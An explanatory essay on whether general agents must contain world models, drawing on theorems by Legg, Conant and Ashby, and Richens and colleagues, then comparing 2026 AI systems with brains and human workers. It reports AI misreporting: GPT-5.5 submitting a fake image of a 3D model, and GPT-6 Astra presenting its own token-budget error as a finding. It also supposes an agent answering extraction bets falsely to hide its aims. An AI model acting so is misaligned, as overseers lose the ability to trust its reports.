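Simple predictors can nevertheless learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if a billion random symbols come first. A program a few lines longer can look for repeats, and so learn a sequence that repeats one random string of a million bits forever, although the shortest description of that sequence is about a million bits long. Once it has learned the sequence, the program has the whole string in its memory, so its learned complexity is about a million bits. Its recipe complexity, which is the only kind Legg's theorem limits, is still tiny.

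### Why most jobs demand less

No job requires a worker to pass Legg's test by learning every sequence up to some level of complexity. People fail this test even at a low level, perhaps a few thousand bits, because a few lines of code can print random-looking digits that nobody could continue without a computer. Since people do their jobs anyway, a machine could match them without passing the test at any higher level.

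The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very unusual, and jobs such as paralegal work or roofing never involve predicting them. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. It can fail only on sequences that repeatedly take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol. For the hundredth symbol, that would be more than 10^30 steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second.

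This short predictor is useless in practice because it is even slower. Legg points out that the theorem also holds when predictors and sequences have limited time, since reversing a guess takes almost no time. A fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a computer can generate nearly as fast. For example, someone with a copy of a trading program could run it first and trade against each of its forecasts. Some jobs involve opponents, but those opponents rarely have a copy of the worker. When nobody is trying to exploit a predictor's mistakes, the theorem gives no reason to think the predictor needs a long recipe.

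The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything. Byrnes's argument does not need one, because a brain that can learn farming, law and rocket design is still very far from being able to learn everything. Hanson may be right that doing most jobs takes many separate tools, but he would need evidence from the jobs themselves to show it.

Legg also showed that once n is above roughly 1,000, nobody can prove in a standard formal system that a particular predictor learns to predict every sequence with complexity up to n bits, even though such predictors exist. He concluded that people would eventually have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. The limit applies only to this extreme kind of generality, so somebody might still prove that a particular system stays within certain bounds.

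### The good regulator theorem

Other theorems concern what an agent must contain once it can do its tasks, however it learned to do them. The best known comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, in which Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it. They thought this meant that the brain must form models of its surroundings.

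In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and its action and the state together determine an outcome. For example, a heating controller sets the boiler according to the weather, and the setting and the weather determine the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

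Suppose that in frosty weather the controller sometimes chooses a setting that gives 20 degrees and sometimes one that gives 17. The temperature would be more predictable if the controller always chose the setting that leads to whichever temperature is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in the same state. If several settings would produce that outcome, an engineer can remove all but one of them. The regulator's action then depends only on the state:

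action = h(state)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, which is a very loose use of the word. If a house stays at 20 degrees without any heating, a controller that never does anything counts as a model of the weather, because "always off" is a constant function of the weather. They acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, since the temperature of a house kept at exactly 5 degrees all year has zero entropy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

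John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, complained in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the exact state of the system, so it has nothing to work out. In his repaired version, the regulator sees some data, stores what it needs, and only later learns which of many problems it has to solve. If it has to store as little as possible and the problems are varied enough, the best regulator must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data. A new employee is in a similar position if they tour a warehouse in the morning and could be asked anything about it in the afternoon. If they knew the question in advance, they would need to remember much less.

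Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the broad claim but weakened what it means to have a model. They proved that whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how they explain the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. Because the theorem covers everything from a thermostat to a person, it cannot show how complex an agent needs to be.

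### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Wentworth's repair suggests that agents need real models when they face many different problems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a quantitative result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They were answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs only a constant exchange between sensing and acting.

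Richens and colleagues study environments with a finite number of states, in each of which the agent chooses an action. They use P for the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A list of all these probabilities is a complete world model, since it is enough to predict the likely results of any series of actions.

Two numbers describe how capable an agent is, the depth n of its goals and its failure rate δ (delta). A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a set number of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest series. The failure rate measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 percent of the time,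 an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 54 percent of the time.

If an agent has a failure rate of at most δ on all goals up to depth n, somebody who can observe its choices can estimate every P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, the model's error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075, when the goals have a depth of 101. At a depth of 10,001, it is at most √(0.5 / 9,000), or about 0.0075. Making the goals about a hundred times as deep therefore reduces the bound on the error to about a tenth.

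The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. For example, a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks, where P is the chance that a push opens it. The robot's goal is to return to the door 50 times and push it each time. It must first bet on how many times the door will open, by turning left for at most k times or right for more than k. The goal has a depth of 101, counting the initial turn, the 50 returns to the door and the 50 results.

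When k is 0, a good agent turns right, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. As the researchers raise k, the agent eventually starts turning left. An agent that makes no mistakes switches at the median number of openings, so dividing that number by 50 gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.5, there is a 55.6 percent chance that the door will open more than 24 times and a 44.4 percent chance that it won't. An agent with a δ of 0.1 must therefore turn right when k is 24, because 44.4 is less than nine tenths of 55.6. When k is 25, the two chances are swapped, so it must turn left. The researchers learn that P is about 25/50 without looking inside the robot or seeing it push the door.

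The formula also allows for large gaps in what an agent knows. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore be competent at fairly long tasks without knowing whether a particular accident happens once in a thousand tries or never. However, even an unreliable agent must have a good model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with a δ of 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at a depth of 10,001, its error for a probability of 0.5 would be at most about 0.022.

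In their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices by a simplified version of the method. These were some of the average errors:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
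|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with the experienced agents. With agents that had seen only 500 steps, the researchers soon recovered all they could. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still worked well as long as the agents performed fairly well on average.

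The experiment was a weak test of Brooks's view, because every agent already had a world model, in the form of probabilities it learned from experience and used to plan. The method had access only to the agents' choices, so the results show that it can recover an existing model from those choices. The claim that agents trained without an explicit model must also have one rests on the proof.

That proof relies on conditions that few jobs meet. It assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the current state, and that it can always get back to any earlier state. A surgeon, for example, can't return to the start of an operation to try another cut. The bets are also unusual goals. A good paralegal might be poor at guessing whether a judge will grant more than 24 of the next 50 motions, and the theorem would then guarantee little about what the paralegal knows.

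### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

If an agent can press one of two buttons and wants a light to come on straight away, it only has to press the one more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 60 and 50 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. In the case that Richens and colleagues use for their proof, every action has the same effect. Any choice is then as good as any other, whatever the probability of the result, so the agent's choices give no information about that probability. An agent that seeks only immediate results can do its task without a world model, though it might still contain one.

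This exception could apply to Drexler's bounded services, but to fewer of them than it may seem. A service that classifies one scan and then stops has an immediate goal. But a service that has a week to build a website has to reach many subgoals in order, despite the time limit, so it faces the same requirement as a general agent, at least for the part of the world its work involves.

### Random choices and hidden states

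The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption. When an agent chooses partly at random, the researcher looks for the point at which turning left becomes more likely than turning right. The failure rate must be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin for each bet already does at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The guaranteed accuracy is also a little worse:

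| Goal depth | Pushes at the door | Largest error if choices are fixed | Largest error if choices are partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.12 |
| 10,001 | 5,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0093 |

Both columns use a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1. The difference is small for deep goals, so an agent can't avoid the need for a world model by acting at random.

Cifuentes also found a simpler set of bets that works for agents with fixed choices. The agent chooses between, for example, three openings in a row and five failures in a row, instead of counting how often the door opens in 50 pushes. With these bets, the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

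Workers rarely see everything that matters, and Cifuentes proved that the result also holds when an agent sees only part of the current state. Surprisingly, this includes worlds in which every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the bets require the agent to know only which outcome is more likely. After the first move, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the door. It can even achieve a goal without finding out that it has done so.

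The result also depends on whether the goals refer to the true state of the world or only to what the agent sees. If all states look the same and the goals refer only to appearances, an agent can achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the true probabilities. For example, if a hospital judges an agent by whether patients recover, the agent has a reason to learn about disease, but if the hospital judges it by what appears on a screen, it may only need to learn about the screen.

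In a real job, nobody tells the worker exactly what kind of environment they're in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that can learn this only from their own experience, so whatever they have worked out about their environment must be in their memory.

### How much detail the tasks demand

The method of Richens and colleagues is a short program that works on any agent that meets their conditions. The world model that it recovers can therefore be only slightly more complex than the agent:

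K(recovered world model) ≤ K(agent) + c

where c covers the method and its settings. An agent that does well on deep goals must therefore be at least about as complex as the world model that its choices reveal. This limits learned complexity rather than the recipe, so a short learning program could still produce such an agent by taking in a very detailed world.

The limit may still be low. The environment in the experiments had at most 500 nonzero probabilities, and a few thousand bits would be enough to record them to the accuracy the researchers reached. Recording them ten times as accurately takes only about 3.3 more bits per probability, so tasks that involve many unrelated facts require a much bigger model than tasks that just take many steps. If the facts follow from a few rules, as in chess, even a huge environment can have a short description. How complex a worker must be therefore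 depends largely on how much its tasks have in common, as in Hanson's argument.

Later work makes the link between tasks and models more precise. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that a low average failure rate over the bets is enough to recover an approximate model, even if the agent does badly at some of them. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that agents that are competent on average across a range of tasks need only a partial model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise defines a world model as something that captures whatever is useful for prediction and decisions.

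Some jobs require knowing more than probabilities. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can cope with many changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. A nurse who moves to a hospital with different equipment needs this kind of knowledge. Nayebi proved that even perfect knowledge of the probabilities is not generally enough to work out what would have happened after a different choice. A lawyer has to work this out to show that a client's injury would not have happened without somebody's mistake.

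The best mathematical argument for the complexity claim is probably that people are part of the environment in most jobs. An agent that manages a long negotiation has to predict how the other side will react to offers, delays and insults. To predict this well, its model might need to contain a lot about human minds. But the agent could have such a model without working like a human mind itself, just as Byrnes's observer can learn how Ahmed gets ice cream without wanting any.

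Nayebi's results come closest to showing that capable agents must resemble people. If two agents almost never fall short on the same tasks, and neither stores more than it needs, they must draw the same distinctions between situations, though each may record them differently. People do fall short, and they remember things they don't need for their work, so this doesn't show that an AI doing the same work would think like them. Nayebi also proved that tasks that fall into separate blocks favour agents whose information is divided in the same way, which gives the many-parts view some support. If conditions keep switching, an agent also needs a lasting record of which conditions it is in. Nayebi compares this record to a basic function of emotion, but the record need not make the agent want anything.

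Richens and colleagues say they proved only that a world model exists in an agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem would apply to a brain, a neural network or an enormous table that lists an action for every situation, if each made the same choices. It therefore does not support Landgrebe and Smith's claim that general ability requires a copy of the brain's workings.

The theorem doesn't show where an agent's motives come from either, because the researchers give the agent each goal. Two agents can have identical world models and opposite goals, just as a locksmith and a burglar may know the same things about a lock. Richens and colleagues hope people can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. That would work only if the agent pursued the goals it was given during the questioning. If it chose its answers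 to serve some other aim, the researchers could end up with a false model and might not notice.

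## How current AI systems compare with brains and with human workers

Theorems about agents in general cannot establish how complex a worker has to be for a real job, because that depends on the work. By late 2026, AI systems were doing some paid work, and researchers could compare them with people directly. A system with about a hundredth as many adjustable connections as a brain could do useful work in many fields. Yet when researchers gave leading systems whole freelance projects in July, the best system failed about five out of six projects.

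### Parameters and synapses

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by at least 100 trillion synapses. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, roughly one for every hundred of those synapses. A mouse's brain also has around a trillion synapses. The count alone is a poor guide to what either can do, since the model can draft a contract, while the mouse can find food and escape a cat in a place it has never seen.

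Parameters and synapses are also different units. A parameter is a single number that developers usually fix before anyone uses a model, while a synapse's strength depends on its chemistry and recent activity and keeps changing throughout life. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues measured synapses from a rat's hippocampus and could distinguish about 26 sizes, which amounts to 4.7 bits per synapse. At that rate, the strengths of 100 trillion synapses would take about 4.7 × 10^14 bits, around 30 times the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each.

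Recording which neurons each synapse joins could take much more space, since picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. In a standard layer of an artificial neural network, every neuron receives all of the layer's inputs, so there is no wiring to record. The brain's wiring may follow patterns that would let us describe it more briefly, but nobody knows by how much.

A model applies the same parameters to the first word of a document and to the ten-thousandth. A brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge on the left and on the right of its field of view, so part of its hundredfold lead is repetition, as Hanson suspected. But a brain cell does more than an artificial neuron, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to reproduce a detailed simulation of one cell from the cortex, and needed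 five to eight layers to do it. There is no agreed way to convert between parameters and synapses.

### How much computation a brain does

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. One of his methods multiplies the number of synapses by how often each receives a signal and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the signal's effect:

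(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1 per second) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

Another method uses the brain's power consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. The laws of physics require at least 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second.

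Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do everything a brain does. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. These estimates cover only hardware, and he warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10^15 operations a second, enough to match a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate. A language model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so Mistral Large 4, with 49 billion active parameters, needs about 10^11 operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 10^13 operations a second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Either these models do much less than a brain does, or they do their part of the work with less computation. Estimates for the brain range from 10^13 to 10^21 operations a second, which is too wide a range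 to tell which.

### Training runs against the 2020 anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used such estimates in 2020 to forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations to train |
|---|---|---|
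| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does from birth to about age 32 | about 10^24 |
| Neural network | A network about as powerful as a brain learns by current methods, with feedback after seconds at one extreme and years at the other | about 10^30 to 10^37 |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after about a human generation | about 10^33 |
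| Evolution | Training repeats the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems | about 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor is 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 operations. The genome anchor treats evolution as the training process and the genome as its product. It assumes that each of about a billion parameters needs one example. Each example is a whole life of a billion seconds, because natural selection gives feedback only on whole lives. The total is 10^15 × 10^9 × 10^9, or 10^33 operations.

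Cotra gave 65 percent of the weight to the neural-network anchors, 10 percent each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 5 percent to the lifetime anchor. The combined median forecast was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

Training runs of known size have long exceeded the lifetime anchor. GPT-4's training used 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 20 of Cotra's lifetimes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26, or 500 lifetimes. Mistral's two-month run on 4,000 processors used at most 2 × 10^25 operations if each processor was as fast as an H100. None of these models could replace workers across most tasks, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods their developers used.

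A child learns from much less language than a current AI model does. By qudent's estimate, an American child overhears about 150 megabytes of language by age ten, which would be around 40 million tokens. A.X K2 trained on roughly 200,000 times as many. Byrnes would take this as evidence that a better learning method exists. But the child also sees, touches and moves things, and an evolved brain does not start with entirely random settings, so the figures do not show how much less data a better method would need.

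Cotra's genome anchor has fared badly for a different reason. It was based on systems with about a billion parameters, each evaluated only after a generation, and developers did not build systems that way. A model with a trillion parameters has over a thousand times more parameters than the genome has bytes, and in imitation learning it gets feedback after every token. The anchor also matched the size of the trained network to the size of the genome, which holds the instructions for building a brain, although a network's weights also hold what it has learned.

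The higher anchors also look too high for many of the abilities that AI now has. Cotra expected better methods to halve the computation required every two to three years, which would bring 10^33 down to between 1 and 3 × 10^32 by 2026. A million H100s running at full speed would need thousands of years to do that much computation. The strongest models of 2026 were trained with far less, and they were already helping to settle famous problems in mathematics. However, they had not caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which was what Cotra set out to forecast. A supporter of the higher anchors could say that the missing abilities are the ones that require the most computation.

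### What the neurons in a language model do

Much of a language model consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes the model's current working state as input, activates to some degree, and adds something to that state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have long struggled to say what individual neurons do because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. For example, one neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

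The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, a neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of concepts, and researchers have to separate them before they can study the network, usually by training a second network.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover the original examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping the model's size and the amount of training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer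 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version were readable.

From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main function. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that look muddled began with one function and then developed related ones. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for much of the difference, but he says the new percentage also depends on what counts as a single function.

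Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view in research for Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

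Cammarata's critics think he has claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much easier than explaining how a million neurons together produce an answer.

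### Easier to read, but hardly simpler

Labelling a model's neurons does not change its description length, because the weights still take as many bits to record. The labels would shorten the description only if people could rebuild the model from them.

Goodfire has taken a small step in that direction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a model from the Qwen family. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced a switched-off neuron with a simulation based on its description, they undid 73 percent of the damage that they considered repairable, but only where the neuron had been strongly active.

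They also found that most neurons hardly matter at any given moment. Their model routes each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activity in those experts, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that researchers can trace a model's behaviour to a small set of neurons, about as small as the set of special features they would need from a second network.

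But larger models use more neurons at once, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 open models. The pseudonymous researchers measured how many neurons each model must keep for every token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed the same trend, though in one the number rose only 1.4-fold.

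These figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons. A catalogue with 50 words on each would run to about 67 million words and still leave out how the neurons affect one another. Their combined effects can be surprising. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. A single vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered the model towards a third, unrelated task when added together.

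There may also be more tangling in the working state that the neurons share. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this shared state because that is where a model most needs to save space. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards more immediate safety problems.

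The findings fit Minsky's and Hanson's picture of a mind with a great many specific parts. They also fit the view that one simple method can produce those parts, since nobody programmed the neuron for "do it yourself". Cammarata used the same method to train image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the learned complexity grew with model size. A small model had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific cars.

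### Whole projects for paying clients

The strongest evidence on how AI systems compare with human workers comes from giving the systems real work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours. Together the projects were worth over $144,000, or about $600 each.

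Each system gets a client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the system's automation rate.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but its rate would have been 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

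Part of the improvement came from how the researchers organised the work. A separate AI critic opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. These differences make it hard to say how much better the model itself was, though they matter little to an employer, who cares about the result and the bill. The July results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what the best systems could do by the end of the year.

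OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, gives a much higher estimate of AI's abilities. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2. The tasks took experts about seven hours on average, and the models received all the material they needed. The freelance projects are longer and involve far more 3D models, video and sound, so a system that writes excellent reports could do very well on GDPval and very badly on those projects.

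How AI compares with human workers therefore depends largely on which tasks are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it can't show what share of ordinary jobs they could do.

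### Task length and the Epoch office

Another way to measure progress is by how long a task would take a person. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was just under an hour, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about a fifth as long. The horizon for software tasks has since grown far beyond an hour.

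The measure is less useful outside programming. 新智元 reports that on the freelance projects, longer tasks were not consistently harder for AI, contrary to METR's assumption. A system that writes thousands of lines of code can fail at a five-minute adjustment to a 3D model, because it has to see whether the shape looks right. A time horizon of a week in programming would therefore not mean that the system could do week-long tasks in other fields.

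Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 percent of the requirements for an employee's work.

Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but someone would have to find it before the result was usable. The models did better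 on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work where they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples.

Epoch had already taken one task, making basic charts, out of the trial. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so staff had begun to hand that step over to it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the employee standard either.

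The results from Epoch and the freelance projects suggest current systems are well short of task-general AI, even counting only computer work. Neither test involves dishwashing, roofing or looking after patients, which Nilsson's employment test would include. But performance on one of the tests improved more than sixfold in under a year, so the gap may not last long.

### Easy questions and repeated tries

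A worker also has to be reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers chose original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and put together groups of four closely related questions.

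The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. These models could solve at least part of every group, so they had the basic ability but did not always use it. Some smaller models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6 percent.

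A small error rate matters more in a long job. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 20 steps in a row right about 54 percent of the time, and 100 steps about 5 percent. Human workers also make mistakes, but they catch many of them, as do AI systems that check their work. The questions are also ones that models tend to get wrong, so the error rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

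About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved vision, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text. People find visual questions easy because they have very good vision, which takes up a large part of the cortex. The human lead on easy text questions has nearly disappeared. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles, has a human baseline of 83.7 percent from nine people. Its makers reported 81.9 percent for Claude Fable, but have since crossed out their statement that people beat every model.

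### Research led by Claude

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason for caution. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI reviewers on the freelance projects, the reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Rating research is a different task, so the same correction may not apply, but an independent check would make the 26 percent estimate more convincing.

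Even if the figure is accurate, it describes a company whose staff build the model, know its weaknesses and can redesign their work around it. Much of that work is programming, where models are strongest and tests catch many errors. A hospital or a building firm could not expect the same share. The rise within six months is still striking because Deutsch would expect research to need a person, although people supervised all of it.

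### Can a strange intelligence do a familiar job?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single scale of intelligence. A system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounted coffee mugs would be hard to place on one. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But there are countless goals and environments, and they think any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments, but few employers would choose the same weights.

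Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects and fall far short in others. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also works the same way inside.

Image classifiers can mistake one object for another after someone makes a change too small for people to see. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues showed that such systems respond consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't detect, although critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. People have optical illusions, and nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence. By this argument, neither a model's failure to count mugs nor its high score on an IQ test shows much about its other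 abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably go too far in rejecting a single scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which would be pointless if a model's results in one field didn't help predict its results in another. Still, rankings vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These models also have similar architectures and training, so they may be more alike than AI systems in general need to be.

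*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but says it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick defines general intelligence as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

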